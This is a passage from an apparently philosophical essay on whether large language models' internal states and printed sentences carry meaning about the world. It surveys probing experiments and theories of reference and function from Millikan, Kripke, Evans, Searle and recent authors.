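Even within a single prompt, a model's states can also carry information that the model doesn't use. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed fruits on small grids, such as a four-by-four grid. Each prompt listed the fruits along a random walk of 48 to 80 steps, each to a neighbouring fruit. A few pairs followed, such as "lime" and "fig", in which the second fruit was two steps to the right of the first. The model then had to complete the pair for a new fruit.

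Earlier researchers had found that models fail at this. Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 solved examples at the start of the prompt, each with the fruits rearranged, and accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. Yet a probe identified neighbouring fruits about equally well with or without the examples. The researchers then erased the part of the activity that the probe relied on, which on most of the grids was two of several thousand dimensions. This lowered the probability of the right answer more than erasing two random dimensions did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained solved examples.

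So the models had information about the grid all along, but used it more when the prompt included examples of how to do so. Matsutani and colleagues point out that this explains only part of the improvement, since examples can also help a model rule out wrong answers. Even when the models failed without examples, they may have been using the grid information to predict the next fruit in the walk, which depends on which fruits are neighbours. A state could therefore have a consumer, and so a content, even if it helped little with the question at the end of the prompt.

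### When a resemblance does some work

These experiments mostly test whether one state carries information about one property. Another approach is to look for a structural correspondence, in which relations among many inner states mirror relations among things outside the model. A street map corresponds to a city in this way. Iwan Williams examines the idea in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He cites work in which the patterns that colour words produce in language models are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together.

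Such resemblances are easy to find. The distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids play no part in how the frog catches flies. And a model's patterns might resemble the colours only because they resemble the statistics of colour words, which resemble the colours. Williams therefore requires the model to exploit the correspondence. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the inner states, and the model's success must depend on how well those relations match the outside structure.

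There is some evidence of sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues studied how language models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" and found a vector that shifts the model from a country to its capital when added to the activity at certain layers. When they took the vector from the question about Poland and added it to a pattern for China, it pushed the model towards "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so it can't be the whole mechanism.

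It is harder to establish whether the model's success depends on the match, because the answer varies with what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" now fails at naming the capital but succeeds at predicting what people write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams holds that human feedback can make accuracy one of a model's tasks. He adds that even a model whose only task is prediction could predict well by tracking the real capitals, much as the clerk who guesses the next word in medical records could do so by tracking the patient's illness.

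He proposes an experiment to find out. In ordinary text, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with its capital, "Abuja". Researchers could shift the patterns in one layer to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which shift improves performance more. They would have to measure performance by the probability of the text for a pre-trained model, and by the truth of the answers for a model trained on human feedback.

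Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They moved the patterns for cities away from the cities' true latitudes and longitudes, and the models got worse at naming the right countries. But the models had only been pre-trained, so on Williams's view the researchers should have scored them on probability instead of truth. They also didn't test the rival correspondence with word statistics. Even the full experiment would be hard to interpret, because later layers learned to work with the patterns the model already has, and either shift might hurt performance just by being unfamiliar. Random shifts of the same size would help show how much of the harm comes from that.

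### Søgaard's case for reference

Søgaard thinks there is already enough evidence that language models have what he calls referential semantics, meaning that their words are connected to things and not only to other words. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model has too little memory to store all its training text, so it has to guess, and guessing well requires a world model, a broad network of related concepts.
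2. The world models of separately trained systems are so alike in structure that software can line them up without a dictionary. It can pair English words with their translations, for example.
3. This would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words in the same language.
4. The models use this structure when they draw inferences, and models whose structure matches other languages or databases of facts more closely also perform better.
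5. So the correspondence is one that the models exploit, which is enough for reference.

The third step seems too strong. English and German speakers live in similar surroundings and talk about similar things, so "dog" and "Hund" should have similar relations to the words around them. Software could match words across the two languages using those relations alone. Matches between language models and image models are better evidence, because pictures aren't words. But Landau and Keren's warning also applies to these matches, since we can't tell from a similarity which of several correlated things a state is about.

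Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing weak reference, to some representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself. He claims empirical support only for weak reference. That claim is reasonable, but Luke's text has strong reference, since "Peano" refers to the man and not to somebody's representation of him.

The fourth step has the weakness that Williams identified. Comparing models shows that structure and performance go together, but a better model might improve in both respects for some other reason. Søgaard also says that a model's success depends on its inferences about things outside the model. The sceptic denies this of models that have only been pre-trained.

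Søgaard also objects to theories on which only chatbots refer. His case is much like the lucky model and its post-trained twin, in that fine-tuning leaves a pre-trained model unchanged. If people then copy both the original and the chatbot, there will be many identical files, and on these theories only some of them refer. Søgaard finds this absurd. It is awkward, but a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in where they came from.

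### Translating activity into English

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. By 2026, researchers also had tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. Suppose one of these tools translates the pattern that leads a model to answer "Canberra" as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". It isn't obvious what would make this translation correct.

A translation of a model's internal state can be correct even when the state is false. If a model has wrongly concluded that a patient has shingles, "the patient has shingles" is a correct translation of its state. Likewise, the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia can't be what makes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a correct translation. Checking translations against the facts would confuse the translator's mistakes with the model's.

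Another way to test whether the translation preserves the information in the pattern is to see whether a second network can rebuild the pattern from the sentence. But "the text continues with 'Canberra'" might pass this test just as well, because the two networks need only use their sentences consistently, as two people can with a private code. A translation tool might also guess a plausible sentence from the topic of the prompt. To rule that out, researchers could change the pattern but not the prompt, then check that the translation changes and that the model's answers change to match it. This is Harding's test for use, with a sentence in place of a label.

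On a teleosemantic account, the translation is right if the sentence is true under the same condition that makes the later layers' response succeed. That condition depends on the model's history, which the pattern may not reveal. The lucky model and its post-trained twin have identical patterns, so any tool that uses only the patterns will translate them the same way. If the historical account is right and their contents differ, no such tool can translate both correctly.

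A more practical problem is that states with alien contents are hard to translate. A state that occurs for any claim likely to survive a quick check has no short English name, so a translator would probably render it as "this is true". That translation would be right for most claims but wrong for the invented details that the judges never look up, which are the ones a developer would most want to catch.

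### Use without selection

A state can pass all of these tests without having a selected-effects function. The Swamp LLM would give the same probe readings and responses to interventions as the model it duplicates. Less exotic cases show this too. The untrained Othello network still carried some information about the board, since a probe misclassified about 26% of the squares, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". Training can't have selected that information, because the network hadn't been trained. And when solved examples lead a model to use its grid of fruits, no weights change. If the grid state has a function, it must derive from a general ability that training favoured, as with the chameleon's new colour.

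The evidence for selection is strongest for Othello-GPT. After training, the board became much easier to read from the model's internal states, and changing those states changes which moves the model predicts. Training rewarded only the prediction of moves, so it very probably strengthened these states because they helped predict moves. For a state about Canberra, the same evidence would show that training had favoured the state, but not whether it did so because the state matched the facts or because it matched the text.

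To find out whether training selected a state for tracking the truth, researchers would have to vary the training. They could train two copies of a model on texts that contain the same common mistakes about capitals, then reward one copy for giving the true capital and the other for repeating what the texts usually say. If a state for the true capital grew stronger only in the first copy, that would be evidence that training had selected it for tracking the truth. If it grew equally strong in both, the reward for truth wouldn't explain its growth. The state might still be about the capital, though, because a model can use the right answer to work out the popular wrong one.

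## Whether outputs have meaning through the language they belong to

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green distinguishes what words mean in a language from what a speaker means by them. Green's Swahili example, "Mbwa anabweka", means that the dog barks. If someone who knows no Swahili reads it aloud from a card, it still has that meaning, and it is false if the dog is asleep, whatever the reader had in mind. Similarly, the sentences a language model prints could be about Peano or Australia simply because they are English, even if none of the model's inner states is about anything but text.

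### Why people keep copying a word

Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* sets out the teleosemantic account of public language. On Millikan's view, words, like hearts, persist because of what earlier ones did. When a diner asks for the salt and somebody passes it, both have a reason to keep using the word "salt" in the same way. The word is a convention because another sound would have worked just as well. Millikan calls the effect that keeps speakers and hearers using a word or grammatical form its stabilising function. The function of the form we use for statements is to give hearers true beliefs.

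Meaning also requires a mapping, as with the bees' dances. "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" corresponds to a possible state of affairs, and sentences of this kind help hearers when that state of affairs is real. Luke's sentence is false, so it fails to perform its function, but it keeps its truth condition, just as a stopped heart keeps its function. None of this depends on what Luke had in mind. Millikan therefore disagrees with Paul Grice's tradition, which explains what words mean by what speakers intend to communicate.

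Grindrod's argument about language models goes roughly as follows:

1. A word has its public meaning on a particular occasion if its stabilising function helps to explain why it appeared there.
2. In the ants' trail, the function explains nothing, because the resemblance to English is a coincidence.
3. A language model learns from a record of people using words for their purposes, and picks up the factors that led them to use a word where they did.
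4. So the function helps to explain the model's words too, and they have their usual meanings.

The main obstacle to finding content about the world in a pre-trained model's states is that training would have gone the same way if Canberra had not been the capital. This argument avoids that obstacle because the relevant selection happened among people, who needed a name for the city long before anyone built the model. Grindrod doubts that pre-training gives a model's states any content about the world, but he still thinks its outputs have meaning.

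He contrasts language models with a bigram model, which chooses each word using only the word before it. He thinks this process is too shallow for a word's function to explain why it appears. That seems too strict for single words. A bigram model prints "salt" because people wrote "salt" after the same word, and they wrote it because it serves its function. The contrast is more convincing for whole sentences, since a bigram model has no way to keep the end of a sentence consistent with its beginning.

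### Names of people we never met

Grindrod reaches a similar result from Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans held that every name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer. Some of this information may be false, but the practice for "Peano" is still about Peano because some people dealt with him directly and could add to the information or correct it. Evans calls these people producers and everyone else who uses the name a consumer. (He means people, not the mechanisms in Papineau's schema.) Everyone who uses "Peano" today is presumably a consumer, but consumers still use the name in the full sense.

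Grindrod proposes that a language model is only a consumer, never a producer, of the names it uses. As evidence that models store the right sort of information, he cites tests in which pre-trained models such as BERT and GPT-2 did fairly well at recognising which words in a text name people, places or organisations. This is a modest achievement, since knowing that "Peano" names a person doesn't distinguish Peano from Gödel, though Luke couldn't have told them apart either.

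Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because many names have several bearers. Grindrod drops this requirement. He suggests that other things could settle which bearer a name refers to, such as how the conversation continues, an idea he takes from Eliot Michaelson.

### Chains that lead back to Peano

On Saul Kripke's picture of names, a speaker needs even less information. Somebody gives a baby a name, and it passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Mandelkern and Linzen rely on this picture when they say that Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano. They think the central question for a language model is whether it belongs to the community that the chain runs through. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to chat, most people would accept that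 his "Peano" refers to Peano. So isolation from the world can't be what keeps a language model out of the community. But Izzy presumably has wishes and thoughts, and these may be why we count him as a member.

Kripke also says that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark, the chain breaks. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very demanding, because children use names successfully without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention.

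In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that a language model can use a name to refer without intending to preserve the name's reference. When people pass a name on, that intention keeps its reference the same. A language model's design does this instead, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts use them.

Green's objection is that models don't use words in "just the same way" as people. Models store words as vectors, and they can't look at a beach ball and call it red. But Koch's argument requires only that the words refer to the same things, and a blind person's "red" refers to the same colour as anyone else's.

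*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* raises a more relevant objection, that training uses texts only as data about word sequences. Somebody could count the occurrences of "and" in a shelf of philosophy books without joining any conversation with Kant. The paper concludes that models' names aren't connected to the chains of use that link names to their bearers, and that models' outputs get meaning from designers who built them to give true answers, as a thermostat's display does. But a model, unlike someone who only counts words, goes on to use them. Relying on designers also has an odd result. Lederman and Mahowald imagine two teams that build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. If meaning came from the designers' aims, only the first team's model could write meaningful text.

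Green prefers an account without Kripkean chains. J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a language, following its grammar. Someone who reads the Swahili card with some sense of which word is the verb performs a phatic act, but dust that settles into the same shapes doesn't. Green argues that language models perform phatic acts because they are sensitive to grammar, and that all their words therefore have their usual meanings, including words like "and" that don't name anything. Koch has since defended the Kripkean approach against him. Sensitivity to grammar can't be enough, though, because a model could learn the grammar of an invented language that nobody had ever used to say anything, and its sentences would still mean nothing. Green's account works only if the words already belong to a language, which depends on their history.

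Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that causal chains cover only names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". Past uses of "democracy" don't lead back to a thing that somebody once named. They are right about Kripke's chains, but Millikan's account can handle "democracy", because people can keep copying a word that is useful in conversation even if there is no thing it names. Her account is less helpful with their other examples, "here" and "us". If a chatbot writes "It's cold here today", it isn't clear what place the sentence is about.

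They also point out that models process tokens, which often aren't words. One tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has no history of its own. This objection is weaker, because Luke's friend still receives the name "Peano" even though Luke's phone handles his message as characters, not words.

Their most basic objection is that only people refer, not words. They still want to be able to check what models write, and to call it false if a model's biography of Peano says "Peano taught in Bologna". They suggest that such a text can be about Peano without referring to him, because it is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. For anyone who wants to know whether the biography is accurate, they concede most of what Mandelkern and Linzen argued for.

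Baggio and Murphy also consider a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They evidently think that the model's fluency would prove nothing about whether its words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, since nobody ever used those trails to say anything, and the example therefore supports the view that history matters to reference.

### Borrowing a concept

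Butlin drew a bolder conclusion from similar ideas, because he applied them to concepts inside a system as well as to the words it prints. His starting point was Tyler Burge's example of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient doesn't fully understand what it is, but he still has a false belief about arthritis. Butlin's argument goes roughly like this:

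1. People can share a concept with experts even if they understand its subject poorly.
2. On one account, they can do this because they are disposed to correct their use of the word, and of the concept that goes with it, to match the experts' use.
3. A chatbot could have the same disposition.
4. So if a chatbot has concepts, they can have the same content as ours.

Butlin imagines a medical chatbot that applies the word "tattoo" to any ink mark on the skin. A patient who has drawn on himself with a marker pen corrects it, and the chatbot changes how it uses the word. Butlin adds that a chatbot could keep track of headaches by relying on people who say they have one, even though it never has headaches itself. A lack of experience does not rule out understanding either, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, could understand "red".

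The conclusion is conditional, and the condition is its weak point. Butlin denied that GPT-3 had concepts of skin or rashes, because its task concerned only words. Deference can explain why a patient's concept is about arthritis and not about aches in general, but it can't turn a state about the word "arthritis" into a state about a disease. The system also needs the right disposition to defer. A chatbot that gives way to every user who contradicts it isn't deferring to experts, and a correction that disappears at the end of the conversation hardly changes its use of the word. The argument is therefore most useful for a system whose states already have some content about the world.

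### Copying without understanding

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop the view that language models transmit human meaning, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs or intentions of their own. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to him, even though nobody meant to make them.

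Unlike a photocopier, a language model produces new sentences all the time. To show that new sentences can also inherit their meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever written that sentence, but it is meaningful, though false. The name comes from one text and the structure from another. By contrast, a program that prints words at random copies meaningful words but would form a sentence only by chance.

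According to Lederman and Mahowald, a language model's sentences are coherent because the model preserves intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. A grammatical string can still be unintelligible, as in their example "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Models trained on intelligible text mostly write intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. This fits well with Millikan's account, which explains why single words keep their meanings but, as Grindrod applies it, explains less about what makes a new combination of words meaningful.

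### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all of this. Their argument has two premises:

1. A string has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has the right intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models can't have them.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

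Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees that it is sports equipment and thinks she has said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They make the same point about pronouns and words like "tall", which depend on a comparison. They then extend it to all words, because any string could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Even in English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain.

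They don't require speakers to think about any of this. An intention can be implicit, and Sita's intention to talk about the animal consists in a thought about the animal explaining her words.

The example shows that an intention can settle what a word means, but not that only an intention can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe a case in which Sita overhears the sentence and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. Her report still means whatever the speaker meant. They would say that she defers to the speaker, which takes an implicit intention. Grindrod replies, following Emma Borg, that a community may need intentions to set up a convention without needing them every time somebody follows it.

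On Millikan's account, history can also pick out one meaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means here, but one can ask which earlier uses of the word explain its appearance. If developers retrained the model without any texts about cricket or baseball, it would presumably still give this answer. If they instead removed the texts about the animal, it probably wouldn't. So the word in the answer comes from earlier talk about the animal. Likewise, the language is English and not one of the infinitely many others because the model learned from English texts.

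This won't resolve every case. If a model prints "A bat is stuck in the window" with no context, both sets of earlier uses might contribute equally. Green accepts that there may be no fact about whether a model's "Aristotle" means the philosopher or the shipping magnate, and he notes that people sometimes speak ambiguously without realising it. Some outputs, but not all, would then lack a definite meaning.

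Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by arguing that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. This is true only at the input, because later layers adjust the vector using the surrounding words. They also argue that a model trained to predict tokens could at most have beliefs about tokens, an inference that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Their better argument is that software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model may give contradictory answers to the same question on different tries. Sita might choose different words on different days, but she would be expressing the same belief. The model's contradictions are good evidence against an intention behind answers that vary, but not against one behind answers that stay the same every time.

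Whether a model has implicit intentions in their sense depends on whether its states have the right contents and explain its outputs. Experiments that alter a model's states can help to show that the states explain the outputs, but whether they have the right contents is still in dispute. So anyone who wants the outputs to have meaning even if the inner states are only about text has to grant the argument's second premise and reject its first.

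Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply to Lederman and Mahowald by imagining that English words had always had quite different meanings but had occurred in exactly the same patterns. A model would have learned the same weights and printed the same strings, so they argue that it isn't really sensitive to whether the strings are intelligible. But a photocopier would also have printed the same marks, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies of a meaningful text have meaning, so a process can preserve meaning without detecting it. They can still say that a photocopier leaves the text unchanged whereas a model rearranges it, but the program that swaps names suggests that rearranging a text needn't destroy its meaning.

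They explain why outputs seem meaningful by saying that readers give the outputs "ersatz meaning". Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text and choose the interpretation that is likely to teach them the most. This explains how people can learn from text that means nothing. It also implies that a reader who took the answer about flying mammals to be about baseball bats wouldn't have misunderstood it. They accept this implication, but it is hard to believe.

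### A mast called Oswin

New names are the hardest case for accounts that explain meaning by earlier uses. Suppose a user asks a model to draw a boat with keyboard characters. The model draws one with two masts and writes, "I'll call the taller mast Oswin. Oswin leans to the left." In the picture, the taller mast leans to the right. The model's second sentence seems false, but nobody had used "Oswin" for this mast before this exchange, because the mast didn't exist until the model drew it.

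| Account | Does "Oswin" refer to the mast? |
|---|---|
| Kripke's chains | Only if the model can start a chain, which normally takes an intention |
| Evans's naming practices | Only once somebody has dealt with the mast directly, as the user can by looking at it |
| Lederman and Mahowald's copying | No, because there is no earlier use to copy |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, but the user can pretend that it does |
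| Millikan's functions | Yes, if the name gets a derived function from the practice of naming things |

Lederman and Mahowald, who raised the problem with a similar example, ask whether human intentions could supply the reference. They consider the people who give feedback in training, the model's creators, the user who writes the prompt and the reader. For each of the first three, they describe a case where the relevant intentions are missing but the model still seems to name things just as well. For example, a program, rather than a user, might produce the prompt by chance. They find the appeal to readers more promising, but it makes meaning too easy to get. If a frog croaked only before rain, and the croak happened to sound like "rain", a listener could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

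They suggest that the model may have intentions of its own. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, meaning that the attribution accurately predicts behaviour in many situations without much work. If a language model meets this standard, it can name a mast as a person would, but then it isn't like a library. This solution also requires the model to behave consistently enough, which is disputed.

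Derived functions, like that of a chameleon's new skin colour, offer a less demanding solution. "I'll call the taller mast Oswin" follows a pattern that people have copied because it lets speaker and hearer use the new name for whatever the description picks out. "The taller mast" already has a meaning in English and fits one thing in the picture. So "Oswin" has the function of standing for that mast before anyone has used it successfully, and "Oswin leans to the left" is false. If the user then writes "Make Oswin shorter" and the model shortens the right mast, the name starts to have a history of its own. The sentence that introduced the name already makes clear what it is for, so it is hard to see what an intention would add, though a follower of Kripke could insist that naming still takes one.

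In their other, less straightforward example, Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take this to be Robespierre, but Saint-Just also served on the Committee and was guillotined on the same day. The text doesn't identify the person, so the conventions of English don't determine whom the name refers to. If it does refer to Robespierre, this is probably because a state in the model was about him and led it to choose those facts. An invented name can therefore refer independently of the model's inner states if the text makes clear whom it names, but probably not if readers have to guess.

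### False sentences without false beliefs

Suppose a model's states are only about text, and it prints the wrong birthday for someone. If words get their meaning through their history, the sentence is still false, and false about that person. Pre-training may have favoured exactly this kind of guess, but the standard that makes the sentence false comes from English and not from the training. The sentence's content is interpreter-independent, like that of Luke's text, although it depends on what many earlier speakers did with the same words. The Swamp LLM's sentences would have no such content, because its weights don't come from anything people wrote. (A word that it repeated from a user's prompt might be an exception, since that would be a copy.)

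But a false sentence doesn't show that the model has misrepresented anything. If someone reads "Mbwa anabweka" (Swahili for "The dog is barking") aloud from a card while the dog is asleep, the sentence is false, but the reader hasn't made a mistake about the dog. Similarly, the meaning of a model's outputs doesn't give content to the internal states that produce them.

Even if a model's outputs have meaning through the language they belong to, it doesn't follow that the model asserts what it prints or that it can lie. A liar has to represent something as false and say it anyway. If a model prints the wrong birthday, the sentence means the same thing whether the model has a state that represents the wrong date, has no information and is guessing, or has a state that represents the right date but was rewarded in training for a different answer.

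## Whether the content is objective, and relative to whom

The sentence a model writes about somebody's birthday is true or false by the standards of English. A state inside the model doesn't belong to a language like English, so if it can be wrong, the standard must come from somewhere else. It might come from people, such as the readers who interpret the model, the designers who built it or the users who give it tasks. The state could then have content, but only relative to those people.

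### Four ways to be relative

Suppose the ants at the picnic trace the letters GIFT. An English reader sees a word for a present, and a German reader sees a word for poison. If the trail means anything, its meaning depends on the reader. The table lists this and three other kinds of relativity, each with a change that would alter the content.

| Content is relative to | Example | What would change the content |
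|---|---|---|
| A reader | The ants' trail | A reader of another language |
| A designer | A cross on a map, which stands for a church | A different key from the map-maker |
| A user | A knot in a handkerchief, as a reminder | A user with something else to remember |
| The subject whose state it is | The frog's state when it sees prey | A frog with different needs |

In the first three cases, the content comes from what somebody thinks. The frog's state would have the same content even if no person had ever seen a frog, and the frog needn't think anything about that state.

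On Papineau's theory, content depends on what the animal needs. Suppose a frog sees a dark, moving speck, and a second species has the same eyes and goes into the same brain state. The second species doesn't eat insects, but follows them to the ponds where it breeds. The state would then have different contents in the two animals, something like "insect" in the frog and "pond this way" in the other. Neander's theory could assign "small, dark, moving thing" to both. On her account, the animals' needs help explain why selection favoured the detector, but the content is what the detector has the function of responding to.

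Content can be relative to a subject without depending on anyone's opinion. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that don't harm people, so whether it is poisonous depends on the kind of animal, but a dog owner who denies that it harms dogs is wrong. Similarly, it can be a fact that the frog's state has a certain content, even though that content is relative to the frog's ends. So on an output-based version of teleosemantics, content is subject-relative even in the animals the theory was designed for.

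Objective content, in the sense used here, is neither given by an interpreter nor subject-relative. The frog's content is therefore not objective. Oddly, a language model might have objective content because it has no needs. The argument goes like this:

1. What happened in a model's training is a fact, whoever reads the model's output.
2. This history sets standards of success for the model's states.
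3. Those standards fix what the states represent.
4. The model has no needs, aims or viewpoint of its own for the content to depend on.
5. So the model's states have objective content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend versions of the first three steps. The fourth goes beyond what they claim.

### Whether training is a physical fact

Developers keep records of what they did, which makes the first step look safe, but Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* gives a reason to doubt even that step. He argues that nothing is a computer because of its physics alone, since a voltage counts as a 0 or a 1 only if somebody treats it as one. On the textbook definition of computation, he says, the wall behind him is running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the program. The training loss is a number, but a chip contains only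 physical states such as voltages, so perhaps the claim that the loss fell is true only relative to someone who reads those states as numbers.

One difference is that the wall's molecules wouldn't have responded in the right way if somebody had typed another letter, whereas a different training text would have left the chips in a different state. Searle accepts that a stricter definition of computation, requiring the right causal relations, could probably exclude the wall, but he still insists that observers assign the 0s and 1s. He may be right, but teleosemantics requires only that certain physical arrangements persisted because of their effects, which can happen whether or not anybody calls a voltage a 1. Searle himself allows that hearts "intrinsically pump blood", and charges in a chip affect one another just as literally.

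### Thumping hearts and tapeworms

Searle's better-known objection is to the second step. He grants that hearts pump, but denies that pumping is their function independently of what we value. Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, quotes the argument from Searle's 1995 book. If we thought the most important thing was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better hearts. If we valued death and extinction above all, we would say cancer's function is to speed death. The causal facts would be the same in every case, so on Searle's view, talk of functions adds only our values to those facts. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, quotes Searle's conclusion that functions "are never intrinsic but are always observer relative".

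If Searle is right, a model's states succeed or fail only relative to an observer, and their content is observer-relative too.

On a selected-effects account, a trait's function depends on why the trait exists, not on what we value. Changing our values wouldn't change why animals have hearts. Speeding death is not a function of tumours, since tumours don't exist because they speed death. The hooks on a tapeworm's head have the function of gripping the gut even if nobody values tapeworms.

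Weber has a different reply. He analyses a claim about function as a relation between four things:

The function of X in system S, with respect to goal state G, is to do φ.

Relative to a feature G of a system S, a part X has the function of doing φ if S's having G depends on X's doing φ. For example, relative to the circulation of blood, the heart's function in the circulatory system is to pump. Such a claim is neither true nor false until G is specified, but then its truth doesn't depend on what anyone values. Weber thinks our interest in survival may explain why biologists look for such truths, but it doesn't make them true.

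This answers Searle, but it makes functions too easy to get for a theory of content. The heart's function is to thump, relative to the goal of diagnosis by stethoscope. A state in a model could have one function relative to low loss, another relative to the user's satisfaction and a third relative to the company's revenue, all equally factual. If any of these goals could set the standard of success, somebody would have to choose among them. On a selected-effects account, the history of selection fixes the goal. For the heart, G is the fitness that led to the selection of hearts. For a state in a model, it is the fall in loss or the gain in reward that led training to keep the state. A model that went through several kinds of training may have several such goals, but which goals it has doesn't depend on anyone's preference.

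Searle could still object that a heart is *supposed* to pump, and that this doesn't follow from any list of causes. Weber thinks the only norm in biological functions is that a thing can fail to do what it is disposed to do. A teleosemanticist needs a little more than this, because a system can be disposed to make mistakes, like a pupil who habitually forgets to carry when adding. History can supply the rest. A state misrepresents when the condition that explains its past successes is missing, whether or not it would be good for that condition to hold. This seems to be enough for error, since a sentence can be false even if nobody minds.

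According to Kroes, Searle holds that an object is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one, yet anybody can find out whether something is a screwdriver. On Searle's view, a model's mistakes could likewise be real and easy to check, which may be all a developer wants, but they wouldn't be mistakes independently of people.

### Standards on loan

Wolfgang Stegemann raises a simpler objection in a comment on the 2026 blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière. He argues that meaning enters the system from outside, through the people who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the output. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, compares models to PID controllers, simple devices that can keep a car at a steady speed. Engineers adjust a controller until it works well, so its states also exist because they guide successful behaviour. This raises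 the question of why a network should be treated differently.

Sheepdogs suggest an answer to Stegemann. Farmers bred collies to keep their sheep together, so a collie's sensitivity to a straying sheep exists because of the farmers' purposes. But those purposes had their effect by determining which dogs had puppies, and the dog's state would still be about the stray if every farmer forgot what collies were for. Similarly, developers' purposes can help cause a model's functions without being part of what those functions consist in. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise treat people's role as part of how a model's states come to have meaning, not as a sign that the meaning is only an interpretation.

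The answer covers only what the training rewarded, not what the developers hoped for. Millière and Buckner mention that designers' intentions might directly assign functions to some artificial systems, and any content that came from those functions would be like the cross on the map. Kroes asks why designers should have this authority. A coin can turn a screw without being a screwdriver, presumably because its designers meant it to be a coin, but that doesn't explain why their intentions matter more than the user's. Neither designers nor users have special authority over content that comes from training. That content depends on the preferences that shaped the weights, which may include those of users whose ratings were used in training.

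A teleosemanticist can accept that Kryszak's controller has a little content too, about the car's speed, because having content doesn't require having a mind.

Content can be about people without being relative to them. The ICML paper holds that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs. Even if that is right, those states could have content that doesn't depend on an interpreter. Similarly, the claim that most tourists think Sydney is the capital of Australia is about opinions, but it is objectively true or false.

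### One history, several contents

The third step, from standards of success to contents, is the weakest. Suppose training rewards 1,000 answers, and every one of them is true, appears in an encyclopedia and would pass a quick check. A state that tracked any one of these properties would have helped to earn all 1,000 rewards, because the three properties differ only in cases that never came up in training.

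Researchers looking for truth inside models have had a similar problem. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes had learned some correlate of truth, such as being a simple, positive sentence from Wikipedia. The researchers had labelled the examples by truth, but those labels also fitted the other property fairly well. A model's training can likewise fit several properties.

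More than one property can explain why a model's statements were rewarded. If the graders relied on a mostly accurate encyclopedia, a statement's appearance in it and its truth both explain the reward. As in the dispute about the frog, the history alone doesn't determine which link in this causal chain fixes the content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about determinate content are misguided if theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. On this approach, a state has whichever content best explains what the system does. This is reasonable scientific practice, but it makes objectivity harder to defend, because the best explanation can depend on what someone wants to explain. A developer investigating false answers might describe a state as failing to track the truth, while a psychologist studying flattery might describe the same state as tracking approval very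 well. If their interests decide between the two descriptions, content depends on the interpreter after all. Frances Egan goes further. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, she regards attributions of content as theoretical posits, not as descriptions of what mental states are like in themselves.

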